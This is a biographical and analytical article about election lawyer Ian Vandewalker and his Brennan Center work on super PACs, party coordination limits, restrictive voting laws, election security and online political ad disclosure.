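# Ian Vandewalker: career and work on campaign finance, election security and AI in elections

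## Who is Ian Vandewalker, and how did he come to election law?

Ian Vandewalker is an American lawyer who works on money in politics. Since 2012 he has been at the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University School of Law. He first worked on campaign finance and voting rights, and later took on foreign interference in elections, disinformation (false information spread deliberately) and generative AI (systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request).

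Ian Vandewalker is senior counsel and manager in the Brennan Center's Elections and Government Program, according to his official biography there, *Ian Vandewalker*. His Bluesky profile gave the same title in November 2025. He was still writing for the center ten days after the 2026 midterms, when *In Top Senate Races, Parties Spend to a Tie* (Vandewalker, 2026) reported that Democrats had held even or nearly even with Republicans in the most expensive Senate contests.

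Relatives and former law clerks of Supreme Court Justice William J. Brennan Jr. founded the Brennan Center in 1995. Its subjects include voting, money in politics, the courts, criminal justice and the powers of government. Michael Waldman is its president, and Chisun Lee directs the program in which Vandewalker works. According to the center's staff page, Lee's job covers research, publications, legislative campaigns, litigation and public advocacy. Vandewalker likewise writes reports, litigates, argues for the center's positions before legislatures and agencies, and speaks for it in the media.

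The institute calls itself nonpartisan, for instance in a job notice on the elections news site electionline, *Senior Counsel, Voting Rights Program*. That claim concerns parties and candidates, and the institute does take sides on policy. In *A New Era of Reform*, Waldman (2026) called for a contractor ban, public financing built on small donations, and a constitutional amendment, all to get big money out of politics. So a Brennan Center report on campaign money comes from an organization that already has a view of what the law should be. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but it matters when the report moves from figures to remedies.

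### Education and early posts

Vandewalker earned a BA in philosophy from New College of Florida in 2001, an MA in philosophy from Indiana University in 2005, and a law degree, cum laude, from NYU in 2008. At NYU he was an Arthur Garfield Hays Civil Liberties Fellow and focused on the First Amendment and reproductive rights, according to a biography from a few years later, Rewire.News' *Ian Vandewalker*. He also served on the board of Law Students for Reproductive Justice.

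Vandewalker clerked for Judge Frederic Block of the federal district court for the Eastern District of New York (2008–09), then spent a year as a fellow in the general counsel's office of the Vera Institute of Justice, a criminal justice nonprofit. From 2010 to 2012 he was a fellow at the Center for Reproductive Rights. He worked on constitutional litigation there, in federal and state courts, according to *Ian Vandewalker*, a CUNY TV profile from his first years in election law. He joined the Brennan Center as counsel in 2012 and has been senior counsel since 2017.

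His biographies give no reason for the change of field, but they show that his focus shifted afterward. The CUNY TV profile describes his work on voting rights and campaign finance, and in 2015 he and Keith Bentele published a law review article on race, voter suppression and the Voting Rights Act. By 2022 the French think tank Institut Montaigne listed his subjects as money in politics and foreign interference. His current Brennan Center biography lists money in politics and disinformation.

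Before any of that he had written two law review articles, one for each half of the Hays fellowship.

### Permission slips for school clubs

The first, *Of Permission Slips and Homophobia* (Vandewalker, 2009), appeared in a Boston University law journal and examined a tactic school boards were using against gay-straight alliances, student clubs that promote acceptance of people whatever their sexual orientation. Federal law prevented boards from banning only those clubs, so they wrote rules for every club. Some rules let parents opt a child out of particular clubs, and others required a parent's signature before a student could join any club. The board in Farmington, New Mexico, considered abolishing all extracurricular clubs to stop one alliance, then settled for permission slips and opt-outs. Georgia passed an opt-out law in 2006, and Utah adopted a written-consent rule in 2007.

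Such a rule is hard to challenge because it treats all clubs alike. Vandewalker's main response relied on the Equal Access Act of 1984, which Congress passed primarily to protect religious clubs. The Act bars federally funded secondary schools that open their premises to student groups from denying a group equal access or a fair opportunity to meet, or discriminating against it, because of what its members say at meetings.

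He relied most on *Hsu v. Roslyn*, a 1996 decision of the federal appeals court for the Second Circuit. A Bible club wanted only Christians as officers, but the school's nondiscrimination policy for all clubs forbade that. The court sided with the club for some of its offices. It reasoned that a rule applied equally to everyone could still deny equal access, just as a uniformly enforced ban on hats might keep Jewish students from meeting for worship.

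Vandewalker applied this reasoning to permission slips. The court in *Hsu* had found a right of expressive association inside the Act, and the Supreme Court had long tied freedom of association to privacy about one's memberships. A student who needs a permission slip has to tell a parent about the club. The requirement therefore hardly affects a chess club, but it may keep gay students who have not come out at home from joining theirs.

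He was frank about which arguments were good. He thought the equal-access claim the "neatest" and the discrimination claim perhaps the "trickiest", because the Ninth Circuit had required proof that a school meant to discriminate. (In a place like Farmington, he argued, the order of events might supply the proof.)

The Constitution gave him a second strong claim, under the test the Supreme Court used in *Boy Scouts of America v. Dale* (2000). A court asks whether the group is expressive, whether the rule significantly affects its ability to advocate its views, and whether the state's interests justify the burden. Most of the work lies in that last question, and Vandewalker went through the interests a state might plead:

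- Safety fails because a signature does not make football any safer, and most clubs carry no risk anyway.
- Family communication fails because a veto is not a conversation. A school could just tell parents which clubs exist.
- Parental rights fail because the classic cases protect parents against state commands, such as a ban on teaching in foreign languages. They give parents no right to have the state enforce their wishes, and a school without permission slips leaves them free to say no at home.

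The third answer is the one opponents would contest, since a state may choose to support parents even where the Constitution doesn't require it to. In *Ginsberg v. New York* (1968), the Supreme Court let a state ban sales of sexual material to minors partly to support parents. Vandewalker replied that the Court in *Ginsberg* assumed the material was harmful, whereas the clubs were harmless and probably did good. He cited research that found benefits from membership. He also suggested that clubs would ease the causes of high suicide rates among gay teenagers, though he presented this as an inference.

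He considered other claims less promising. A right of *intimate* association seemed weak because school clubs recruit openly and their membership changes every year. He thought invoking the right to sexual privacy from *Lawrence v. Texas* (2003) would add nothing and might backfire by conceding the opponents' point that the clubs were about sex.

Vandewalker had no decision striking down a permission-slip rule to support his case. *Hsu* was one circuit's ruling about club officers, and that court had warned that the right might be weaker inside a public school. A federal court in Texas had ruled the other way in 2004 and let a school keep a gay-straight alliance off campus. Vandewalker had a decent argument that the Texas court's reasoning would make the Act's exceptions so broad that the Act would protect very little.

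One passage in the 2009 article touches on his later field. To say when government may force people to reveal their associations, he borrowed a test from *AFL-CIO v. FEC* (2003), a case involving the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the US agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. Courts weigh the burden on the people exposed against the government's interest in disclosure, and ask how closely the rule fits that interest. He used the test to argue against disclosure, while advocates who want political donors named, including his later employer, need it to favor disclosure. Both results can be right, because a voter's interest in knowing who pays for a campaign differs from a parent's interest in vetoing a club. The passage is only a few citations in a 42-page article about schools, so it is weak evidence that he was already planning a career in election law.

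### Abortion counseling and medical ethics

The second article, "Abortion and Informed Consent: How Biased Counseling Laws Mandate Violations of Medical Ethics", opened an issue of the Michigan Journal of Gender & Law in 2012, the year he changed fields. Vandewalker used "biased counseling law" to mean any law that makes doctors disclose information designed to discourage a woman from ending her pregnancy. He argued that doctors who obey such laws violate the ethics of their profession.

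The charge rests on the purpose of informed consent, which is to let a patient make her own decision using accurate and relevant facts. When a legislature selects facts to discourage her from having an abortion, the doctor has to use the consent procedure to steer her. If the required script is also false, the doctor has to mislead her as well. By 2015, 35 states required counseling before an abortion, and 27 of them dictated its content, which in several states included scientifically inaccurate claims.

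"Biased counseling" is the opponents' name for these laws. The American Civil Liberties Union was using it in 2001, when its *Biased Counseling Against Abortion* complained that sponsors preferred labels such as "Informed Consent" and "Women's Right to Know". Sponsors argued that a state may prefer childbirth and say so. In *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* (1992), the Supreme Court largely agreed, upholding a Pennsylvania law that required counseling, with state-prepared materials, at least 24 hours before the procedure. The Court said states could require truthful, non-misleading information as long as they put no "undue burden" on the woman's choice. A law could therefore violate medical ethics, as Vandewalker understood them, and still be constitutional.

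*Dobbs v. Jackson Women's Health Organization* (2022) removed even that limit. The Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade* and *Casey* and held that the Constitution confers no right to abortion. As far as that right is concerned, states can now ban abortion or discourage it however they like. Doctors can still argue that a compulsory script violates their freedom of speech, a question on which federal appeals courts had already split. The ethical argument is also unaffected, because it never depended on a constitutional right to abortion.

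Vandewalker's argument may now do better under state constitutions. Michigan voters added a right to reproductive freedom to theirs in 2022, and abortion clinics and a medical students' group then challenged the state's 24-hour wait and uniform counseling. The Michigan Court of Claims (2026) set out a standard that requires such rules to fit accepted clinical practice and not interfere with the patient's decision-making. That gives legal force to an objection close to Vandewalker's. Elsewhere, concern has partly shifted from doctors having to say too much to doctors saying too little. *Doctors' duty to provide abortion information* (2023) suggests that health care providers often hesitate to point patients to reliable information.

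### The law of political money in 2012

By the time Vandewalker joined the Brennan Center, two court decisions from 2010 had changed the rules he would work on. Both built on *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), in which the Supreme Court allowed Congress to cap contributions to candidates, because a large gift can buy a favor, but not independent expenditures. An independent expenditure is money spent to support or oppose a candidate without coordinating with any candidate or party. If an outside group does cooperate with a campaign, its spending legally counts as a contribution. The Court thought uncoordinated spending was worth less to the candidate and so was less likely to buy a favor.

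A separate ban still kept corporations and unions from using their general funds this way. The Supreme Court struck down that ban, 5–4, in *Citizens United v. FEC* in January 2010. The majority reasoned that only corruption or its appearance could justify limiting such speech, that independent expenditures cause neither, and that it makes no difference if the speaker is a corporation. The ban on corporate gifts to candidates stayed in place, and eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure requirements.

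Two months later, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *SpeechNow.org v. FEC* that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can donations to a group that does nothing else. It struck down the $5,000 annual cap on individual donations to such groups, though they still had to register and report. The ruling led more directly to the super PAC than *Citizens United*, which people often credit with creating it. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on independent expenditures but may not give to candidates. Super PACs spent roughly $60 million on the 2010 elections and roughly $600 million on those of 2012.

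Super PACs must name their donors, but a donor can be a nonprofit that keeps its own donors secret. Nonprofits can also buy political advertising themselves. Reformers use the term "dark money" for political spending by groups that do not disclose their donors, and it has kept growing. In September, Waldman (2026), in *$1 billion in Secret Cash Is Reshaping the Midterms*, cited a *New York Times* count of $1 billion for the year so far. By mid-October, the figure in Waldman (2026), in *The Campaign Finance Scandal Is What's Legal*, was $1.3 billion. The *Citizens United* majority had counted on disclosure to let citizens judge who was speaking, so these sums pose a problem for its reasoning even if one accepts the rest.

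The FEC enforces these rules. It has six seats, no party may hold more than three, and it takes four votes to open an investigation. Defenders say this design stops one party from using the agency against the other. It also means that a party-line split ends a complaint, and Waldman calls the agency "toothless". The FEC's rules on coordination matter most here, because both 2010 decisions assume that outside groups act independently of campaigns. Vandewalker set out to check that assumption in his reports on super PACs.

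## What did he find about super PACs and the candidates they support?

Vandewalker found that the richest groups backing a candidate usually had close ties to that candidate. According to press reports, every outside group that raised $10 million or more for a presidential contender in the first half of 2015 had close ties to that contender. Such ties are mostly legal because of how federal law defines coordination.

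### How the coordination rules work

Spending counts as coordinated, and so as a contribution, when someone makes it in cooperation or consultation with a candidate, or at the candidate's request or suggestion. For advertising, the FEC uses a three-part test, and an ad must meet every part:

- Payment: someone other than the campaign pays for the ad.
- Content: the ad is of a kind the rules cover. It might ask people to vote for a candidate, reuse campaign material, or name a candidate shortly before an election.
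- Conduct: the campaign and the group dealt with each other in one of several listed ways. Perhaps the candidate asked for the ad or discussed it in substance, or a former aide used the campaign's private plans to make it.

The coordination test applies to each ad separately, so a candidate's former campaign manager may run the super PAC. The conduct rule for former aides and shared consultants covers only work for the campaign in the previous 120 days, and it applies only if the person uses or passes on information that matters to the ad. Campaigns also post silent footage of the candidate online for anyone to use. The rules restrict republishing campaign material, but the FEC has deadlocked over whether using clips counts as republishing.

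Some activities fall outside the test. In *Candidates & Super PACs*, Vandewalker's colleague Brent Ferguson described how the group Correct the Record planned to work openly with Hillary Clinton's 2016 campaign. The group argued that this was legal because it would only post unpaid material online. In 2024 the FEC advised that door-to-door canvassing is also exempt.

### What a donor with $1 million could do

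In 2015, a donor could give the presidential campaign of Jeb Bush, the former governor of Florida, at most $5,400, with $2,700 for the primary and $2,700 for the general election. But the donor could give $1 million to Right to Rise USA, a super PAC supporting Bush and run by Mike Murphy, who had worked on Bush's campaigns since 1998.

As a declared candidate, Bush could ask a donor for up to $5,000 for the super PAC. Ferguson explained that he could also be the main speaker at its fundraiser and let someone else ask for the rest. The $5,000 cap seems to prevent little if the candidate can be in the room while someone else asks for more.

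Bush had even more freedom before he declared. In the five months before his announcement, he headlined at least 39 fundraisers for the super PAC, some with a suggested donation of $100,000. Two watchdog groups complained that he was already legally a candidate and was breaking the rules. Just after the campaign launched, Murphy told donors that he could no longer coordinate with it but was "well informed as of a week ago".

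The limit on direct contributions to a candidate is now $7,000 for the primary and general election together, a figure Justice Elena Kagan used in a 2026 dissent that Ballotpedia quoted.

### One-candidate groups in the 2014 Senate races

Vandewalker's *Election Spending 2014* (2014) covered nine Senate races that the Cook Political Report, an election newsletter, rated as toss-ups. He used spending reported to the FEC through September 30. He counted a group as single-candidate, or a "buddy group", if everything it spent in that election cycle favored one candidate or attacked that candidate's opponents.

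The ten largest groups had spent nearly $27 million, and only four of them fully disclosed their donors. The biggest, the Kentucky Opportunity Coalition, spent $7.6 million on ads attacking the opponent of Mitch McConnell, the Senate Republican leader, and named no donors. It spent $1.8 million of that airing an ad with footage McConnell's campaign had produced.

Where groups did name donors, Vandewalker compared their lists with the campaigns'. He found 76 people who had given a candidate the legal maximum for the primary or the general election and had also given to that candidate's buddy group, $3.4 million between them. Nine groups took money from individuals, and four of those got at least 99 percent of it from such "double-dipping" donors. (The Nation's *Secretive, Deep-Pocketed Shadow Campaigns Pervade Midterms* wrongly applied the 99 percent to all the groups.)

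Some of Vandewalker's best evidence, because it comes from official filings, is that donors gave a candidate the legal maximum and then gave more to a super PAC supporting that candidate. The filings can't prove that the candidate helped them do this.

Put Alaska First, the second-largest of the one-candidate "buddy groups" in 2014, backed the Democratic senator Mark Begich but got almost all its money from Senate Majority PAC, which worked to keep the Senate Democratic. Buddy groups mostly supported Republicans that year. Excluding Put Alaska First, pro-Democratic groups spent $1.6 million rather than $8.3 million, compared with $20 million by pro-Republican ones.

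### "Shadow Campaigns"

In *Shadow Campaigns* (Vandewalker, 2015), he counted the money that 21 presidential candidates, and the outside groups dedicated to each, raised from January 1 to June 30, 2015. He identified the groups from press reports, lists kept by two transparency organizations, and the groups' own names and statements. Spending patterns would have been a better guide, but it was too early to use them.

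A shadow campaign was a group with reported ties to its candidate. Vandewalker accepted five kinds of tie:

- The candidate raised money for the group, for example by headlining an event.
- The candidate or a spokesperson publicly signaled approval, for example by including the group's money in the campaign's own fundraising announcements.
- The group employed or worked with someone who had held a senior post with the candidate.
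- Associates of the candidate, such as former aides or old friends, founded the group.
- The group and the campaign shared a vendor for strategic work such as polling. He never counted a group on this tie alone.

The campaigns had raised $129 million and the outside groups $283 million. Of the outside money, $273 million went to shadow campaigns, and $270 million went to groups that could take donations of any size. All ten groups that raised at least $10 million had reported ties to candidates, as did 24 of the 28 that raised more than $1 million. Bush was the extreme case, with $108.5 million in his shadow campaign and $11.4 million in his official one.

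The definition is broad enough to include a group started by a candidate's old friend, and reporters probably look harder for ties at rich groups than at poor ones. But the finding doesn't depend on the loosest ties. Groups that employed or worked with a candidate's former senior staff raised $213 million, about three-quarters of all the outside money.

The comparison with the campaigns is less reliable. Scott Walker, Chris Christie and John Kasich declared after June, so their campaigns had reported nothing while their shadow campaigns had raised $52 million. Without that money, the outside groups still lead, but by about 1.8 to 1 instead of 2.2 to 1. Campaigns can also catch up. In 2012 Barack Obama's campaign eventually raised nine times as much as the super PAC supporting him, and Vandewalker acknowledged that the 2016 balance might change too. On the other hand, his totals left out nonprofits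 that hide their finances, which understates the outside groups' lead. He put those nonprofits' presidential fundraising at $30 million or more over three years.

Super PAC money did not decide the race. Bush dropped out in February 2016. Donald Trump, who won, had no shadow campaign in the data, and neither of the two super PACs formed to support him had reported raising more than $200. Vandewalker was more concerned with what a winner might owe donors than with whether super PACs could buy elections.

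### The parties' own outside groups

In *Election Spending 2016*, Vandewalker examined ten close 2016 Senate races and found $321 million in outside spending by the end of September. More than half came from three sources: the Republican Party and its allied groups ($77 million), the Democratic Party and its allies ($60 million), and the political network of the industrialists Charles and David Koch ($42 million).

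He called the allied groups "shadow parties". Former top staff of party leaders or committees ran the groups, which spent money much as the party did but could take unlimited and sometimes secret donations. The Democratic groups outspent their party's Senate committee three to one, and the Republican groups outspent theirs two to one. Through August, eleven donors who each gave $1 million or more supplied 79 percent of the money that the main Republican super PAC, the Senate Leadership Fund, received from individuals and corporations.

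Groups supporting a single candidate accounted for 11 percent of spending in 2016, down from 18 percent in 2014, according to a Brennan Center release that Common Dreams (2016) carried a week before the election. In 2014 Vandewalker had described such groups as growing in significance, but two years later he reported that they were no longer growing in significance in Senate races. Total outside spending on Senate elections rose from $220 million in 2010 to $486 million in 2014, according to a Brennan Center follow-up to the 2014 study.

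### Stronger parties as a remedy

A year before the 2016 election, Vandewalker and Daniel Weiner, a colleague who had advised an FEC commissioner, proposed a way to draw money back from these groups. In *Stronger Parties, Stronger Democracy*, Vandewalker and Weiner (2015) argued that the law should help official party committees compete because the alternatives are worse. Party committees must name everyone who gives more than $200, they register voters, and they have reputations to protect after the election. In 2014, the Democrats' Senate committee got 44 percent of its contributions from people who gave $200 or less, while Senate Majority PAC got less than a tenth of one percent that way.

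Their preferred reform was public funding. With a five-to-one government match on small donations, a $500 gift would be worth $3,000 to the party. They also suggested loosening federal regulation of state parties and raising the donation amount at which parties must name donors.

Vandewalker and Weiner also suggested raising or abolishing the limits on coordinated party spending, which capped what a party could spend in consultation with its own candidate. The limits existed to stop donors from using the party to get around the cap on contributions to candidates. Vandewalker and Weiner thought the spending limits made little sense for money that parties had raised under reasonable and fully enforced contribution limits.

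They attached the conditions that the FEC first start enforcing the law and that parties not be able to use money from the special high-limit accounts Congress created in 2014. In the Brennan Center's *Letter to the New York Times* (2015), they also opposed unlimited gifts to parties. They calculated that one person could give more than $2.5 million to a single party's state and national committees in the 2016 cycle, so parties were not short of rich donors.

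On June 30, 2026, the Supreme Court abolished the limits on coordinated party spending without the conditions. It ruled 6–3 in *NRSC v. FEC* that the limits violate the First Amendment, overruling its own 2001 decision upholding them. The FEC's *Supreme Court finds limits on coordinated party expenditures unconstitutional* (2026) explains the Court's reasoning that government may restrict campaign money only to prevent quid pro quo corruption, meaning money in exchange for official acts, or the appearance of it. The Court also reasoned that three other safeguards already deal with donors who try to use the party as a conduit: the limits on gifts to candidates, the rule that a gift earmarked for a candidate counts against those limits, and disclosure.

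Kagan answered that a party could now serve as a campaign's second checking account. A donor limited to giving the candidate $7,000 could give the party up to half a million dollars to pay the candidate's bills. Vandewalker and Weiner had worried about the same route in 2015, so they wanted enforcement fixed first.

The challengers had quoted the Brennan Center's policy view to support their case. In a brief that Weiner signed and Vandewalker did not, the Brennan Center replied that repeal might be good policy but that Congress should decide, as part of a larger package. The distinction is sound, but it meant the Brennan Center was defending limits it had suggested ending. McConnell (2025), in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Senator McConnell in Support of Petitioners*, also cited Vandewalker's 2020 review of a decade of super PACs.

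The ruling will test part of the remedy. The law firm Covington's *Supreme Court Decision in National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* (2026) predicted that spending power would shift toward the national parties. In *NRSC v. FEC* (2026), Miles, Rothbloom and colleagues at the law firm Skadden expected parties to attract more donors but super PACs to stay popular. The second forecast looks safer because the decision left the limits on gifts to parties in place, as Akin Gump's *Supreme Court Strikes Down Federal Limits on Coordination* points out. Anyone with $10 million to spend therefore still needs a super PAC.

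### MAGA Inc.

By then the largest super PAC was MAGA Inc., the main one supporting Trump, who could not run for president again. It raised $305 million between the 2024 election and the end of 2025, Vandewalker reported in the Brennan Center's *Pro-Trump Super PAC Raises Record-Breaking $305 Million* (2026). Donors of $1 million or more gave 96 percent of it. The total had been $198.9 million at the end of June 2025, according to an earlier Brennan Center analysis, *Unprecedented Big Money Surge for Super PAC Tied to Trump* (2025).

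Super PACs tied to presidents in earlier terms raised far less over the same stretch after their elections, according to the inflation-adjusted chart in the Spanish edition, Vandewalker (2026), *Súper-PAC pro-Trump recauda una cifra récord de $305 millones*. Those tied to Joe Biden raised $57.3 million, those tied to Trump in his first term $4.2 million, and those tied to Obama, the other president barred from running again, about $635,000. The pro-Trump super PAC raised another $35.6 million in March 2026, according to Allison (2026), *Trump, GOP Stockpile $1 Billion in Cash Ahead of Midterms*.

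Trump has no campaign, so MAGA Inc. isn't a shadow campaign in the 2015 sense. It may be better evidence of what worries Vandewalker, because its donors can't be giving money to re-elect Trump. Some may have wanted to help his allies in the midterms, but by early February the group had spent only $1.7 million on a candidate. The news site NOTUS reported that the group had held dinners that Trump attended and that cost $1 million or more a plate.

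Vandewalker listed donors who later got something they wanted, or whose relatives did. Paul Walczak, who had pleaded guilty to tax crimes, received a pardon weeks after his mother gave $1 million, and his pardon application mentioned her political donations. Other donors became ambassadors or ran agencies. The timing does not prove that any of these donations were exchanged for favors. Presidents of both parties have appointed donors as ambassadors, and some of MAGA Inc.'s backers had supported Republicans for years.

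The older pattern continues in the states. In their February round-up, *Resumen sobre el dinero en la política*, Vandewalker, Petry and Weiner (2026) noted that Nevada Governor Joe Lombardo's re-election campaign advertised $15 million in cash, a total that included money from two "affiliated" PACs. Under the 2015 definitions, that announcement alone would have been enough to classify both PACs as shadow campaigns.

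### Are such groups independent?

A super PAC with close ties to a candidate can still be legally independent, because the legal test is whether the candidate was involved in a particular expenditure. A candidate's former chief of staff can run a super PAC for years without discussing a single ad with the candidate. Vandewalker used the ordinary meaning of "independent" when he said in a 2015 Brennan Center release that the biggest money was going to groups that seemed "the least independent, by any common-sense understanding of that word".

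The dispute is over whether the legal definition achieves its purpose. Right to Rise is hard to reconcile with the assumption in *Buckley* that outside spending is worth less to the candidate. According to press reports Vandewalker collected, Murphy knew the campaign's thinking up to the week before, had film he had shot with Bush, and was due to take over advertising, direct mail and phone banks. The argument against *Buckley*'s assumption is much weaker for a group whose only tie to the candidate is that an old friend founded it.

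Defenders of unlimited outside spending argue that people who have worked for a candidate are the most likely to want to campaign for him, and that donors sensibly prefer to fund people who know what they're doing. A cap would limit how much these people could say about an election, and the officeholders they might want to criticize would write it. The Cato Institute's *NRSC v. FEC* argues that only quid pro quo corruption or its appearance can justify such limits, and the Court now agrees. Under that standard, gratitude and access don't count as corruption. Vandewalker's totals show that a lot of money can bypass the contribution limits, but they don't show that officeholders sell decisions.

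That objection is strong against a cap on outside spending and weaker against stricter coordination rules, which the Court has upheld. In proposals that cite his figures, the Brennan Center calls for barring candidates from raising money for the super PACs that back them, making campaign staff wait a few years before joining one, and treating ads with campaign footage as contributions. Connecticut and California already have rules against candidates raising money for such groups. Under these proposals, a donor with no link to the campaign could still spend any amount. The waiting period is the hardest to defend, because it would keep people out of political work whether or not they had inside information to pass on.

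## How did his work extend to election security and online disinformation?

Vandewalker studied super PAC spending and, during the same period, laws that make it harder to vote. His work on the 2016 election combined the two subjects, because Russian operatives had both bought political ads and tried to keep some Americans from voting.

### Race and restrictive voting laws

Until 2013, the Voting Rights Act of 1965 required certain states and counties, most of them in the South, to get federal approval before changing their voting rules, a step known as preclearance. In *Shelby County v. Holder*, the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval. The Court called the formula outdated, citing gains in minority registration and turnout.

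"Vulnerability in Numbers" (2015), by Vandewalker and Keith Bentele of the University of Massachusetts Boston, examined where legislators proposed and passed voting restrictions such as photo ID requirements and cuts to early voting. Bentele had already studied why states adopt such laws, with Erin O'Brien, in *Jim Crow 2.0* (2013). According to the 2015 article's abstract on Election Law Blog, restrictions were associated with larger African American populations and with increases in minority turnout. Vandewalker and Bentele also scored states' voting systems on nine measures of access, including ID rules, absentee voting and same-day registration. States with larger Black shares of the population tended to have less accessible systems, McElwee reported in *Our Election System's Anti-Minority Bias Is Even Worse Than You Think*.

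Their evidence indicated that the rising turnout the Court took as a sign of progress was a risk factor for new restrictions. They wanted Congress to write the racial factors into a new preclearance formula, which it has not done. They also thought the findings could help people suing under Section 2 of the Act, which they described as prohibiting voting laws with a discriminatory effect.

An association like this can't show why legislators voted as they did. Black voters mostly support Democrats, so a Republican legislature that cared only about winning might target many of the same people as a racist one. Vandewalker and Bentele called the results "consistent with" an effort to suppress minority voters who lean Democratic, but only "suggestive" of racial discrimination. A later Brennan Center study by other researchers came somewhat closer to identifying motive by looking at individual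 sponsors. A legislator was likeliest to sponsor a restrictive bill if the state was among the most diverse and the legislator's own district among the whitest, according to Facing South's *Racial backlash drives restrictive voting laws, study finds* (2022).

How many people these laws stop from voting is less clear. The political scientist Bernard Fraga, in an article excerpted on Election Law Blog, agreed that restrictions appear where lower minority turnout would help Republicans. But he found that states with such laws tend to have higher minority turnout, before and after adopting them. In Texas, he and Michael Miller found that ID laws fell harder on minorities, though not nearly enough to explain the turnout gap. Vandewalker's colleagues reported in the Brennan Center's *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout, 2008–2022* (2024) that the gap was widening, especially in counties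 that had lost federal oversight. None of this undermines the 2015 finding, which concerns where the laws pass.

### Voting machines and voter rolls

In June 2017, Lawrence Norden and Vandewalker published *Securing Elections from Foreign Interference*, which focused on the equipment that runs elections. Norden, the first author, had already written a Brennan Center report on aging voting machines.

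US intelligence agencies had concluded that Russia got into parts of several state or local election boards' systems, but not the parts that count votes. Bloomberg had reported that Russian hackers hit systems in 39 states and that intruders in Illinois tried to delete or alter voter data. Norden and Vandewalker stressed that there was no evidence that hackers had changed any vote count. As an example of what hackers might do, they cited Ukraine's 2014 presidential election, when attackers disabled the voting system days before the vote and experts later found a virus designed to declare an ultranationalist party the winner.

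The United States is harder to attack all at once because it has more than 8,000 election jurisdictions and most of its voting machines are not connected to the internet. But election offices use memory cards to load ballots onto the machines, and one infected computer could program hundreds of cards. In Michigan, three-quarters of counties left the programming to two companies with about 20 employees each. Fourteen states still used some machines that kept no paper record, so a recount could not have exposed a fault in the software.

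Norden and Vandewalker asked Congress to help replace the paperless machines, at an estimated cost of $130 million to $400 million. They also wanted Congress to require officials to audit federal elections by comparing a sample of paper ballots with the machine totals. Only 26 states required audits then, and many of those audits were too weak to catch an error that changed the result. Norden and Vandewalker proposed another grant program to pay for security checks and upgrades to voter registration databases, which were at least ten years old in 41 states.

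Congress gave states $380 million for election security in March 2018 and another $425 million in December 2019, but it did not require audits. Most of the paperless voting machines are no longer in use. Many security experts had asked for the same changes, so it is hard to say how much this report contributed.

### Foreign money and the gap in online advertising law

In April 2018, the two published *Getting Foreign Funds Out of America's Elections*, this time with Vandewalker as first author. Unlike the 2017 note, his author note here mentions testimony before Congress and in state and local legislatures.

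Federal law had long banned foreigners, except lawful permanent residents, from spending money on US elections. Vandewalker and Norden identified three ways around the ban: online ads, dark money groups and companies with foreign owners.

The evidence was strongest for online ads. Russian groups spent at least $400,000 on political ads across Facebook, Twitter and Google, using accounts that posed as American. Facebook estimated that 11.4 million of its users saw the paid ads, while the same accounts' unpaid posts reached more than 126 million. The ads helped build that larger audience because a user who clicked "like" on one automatically began following the account. These figures measure exposure, not whether anyone voted differently. Vandewalker and Norden thought the spending was a national security threat whether or not it affected the election result.

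Much of it went unreported because of a gap in the law. Sponsors already had to disclose online ads that explicitly asked people to vote for or against a candidate, but they could avoid that rule by attacking a candidate without mentioning the vote. In 2002, Congress addressed this tactic on television and radio by creating a category called "electioneering communications". It covers ads that name a candidate within 60 days of a general election or 30 days of a primary, and anyone who spends more than $10,000 on them must disclose it. Congress did not include online ads, which the Honest Ads Act, a bipartisan Senate bill from 2017, would have added.

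| What the ad does | Television and radio | Internet | Internet under the Honest Ads Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for a vote for or against a candidate | Sponsor discloses spending | Sponsor discloses spending | Sponsor discloses spending |
| Names a candidate shortly before an election | Sponsor discloses spending above $10,000 | No duty to disclose | Same rule as television |
| Discusses a national political issue | Station keeps a public file of purchases | No duty to keep a file | Major platforms keep a public database |

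The bill would also end exemptions that let some online ads omit the sponsor's name, and would require ad sellers to take reasonable steps to keep foreign buyers out. Vandewalker and Norden wanted to go further by keeping information about the source attached to paid posts when users shared them. On Facebook and Twitter, the "sponsored" or "promoted" label disappeared from shared posts. They also wanted an exemption letting platforms withhold a buyer's identity if disclosure would probably lead to threats or reprisals.

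The public database may matter more than the rule on naming candidates, since most of the Russian ads named none. Disclosure is also hard to use against foreign agents, who are already breaking the law and can lie on a form. Vandewalker and Norden reasonably answered that a false filing gives investigators a lead and a missing one should alert them, though both depend on someone looking.

Vandewalker and Norden had less evidence on dark money. They acknowledged that there was no public proof that Russia had used dark money groups, only a reported FBI investigation into whether a Russian banker had sent money through the National Rifle Association. A better example was a California corporation owned by Chinese citizens, which had given $1.3 million to a super PAC backing Jeb Bush. The FEC fined both the company and the super PAC in 2019. Vandewalker and Norden supported a proposal to bar a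 company from election spending if foreigners owned 20 percent of it, or a foreign government owned 5 percent. A 20 percent limit would bar some mostly American-owned companies from spending, which makes it more vulnerable in court than a ban on majority-foreign firms.

Congress did not pass the Honest Ads Act, though the House included its provisions in a larger bill in 2019. In 2022, the FEC updated its rules on naming the sponsors of paid online ads, but it could not by itself extend the 2002 law to the internet.

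Some states acted sooner. Washington and New York tightened their rules for online ads in 2018, and Vandewalker and Norden hoped that platforms would find it easiest to apply such rules nationwide. Instead, Google and Facebook announced that they would stop taking ads for state and local elections in Washington. In 2019 a federal appeals court blocked Maryland, on First Amendment grounds, from making newspapers publish information about the political ads on their websites.

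### Measuring online ads in 2024

There is no federal disclosure rule for platforms, so researchers can use only the data the companies choose to release. Vandewalker and his colleague Eric Petry used this data for the 2024 election, working with OpenSecrets, which tracks political money, and the Wesleyan Media Project, which studies political advertising.

Their first analysis, the Brennan Center's *Online Political Spending in 2024* (2024), found $619 million in political ads on Google and Meta from January 2023 through August 2024, counting only advertisers that had spent at least $5,000. About 45 percent of the money came from spenders that may hide some or all of their donors. That share includes $109 million from almost 2,700 groups whose legal form the researchers couldn't identify. They thought most of these were dark money groups, but without them the share drops to about 28 percent.

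The Brennan Center published its final count in July 2025 in *Online Ad Spending in 2024 Election Totaled at Least $1.9 Billion* (2025). Meta accounted for more than $1 billion and Google for $846 million, with $27 million on Snap and $24 million on X. The true total is higher because some platforms publish no spending data, and the available data doesn't include payments to influencers (people with large followings on social media).

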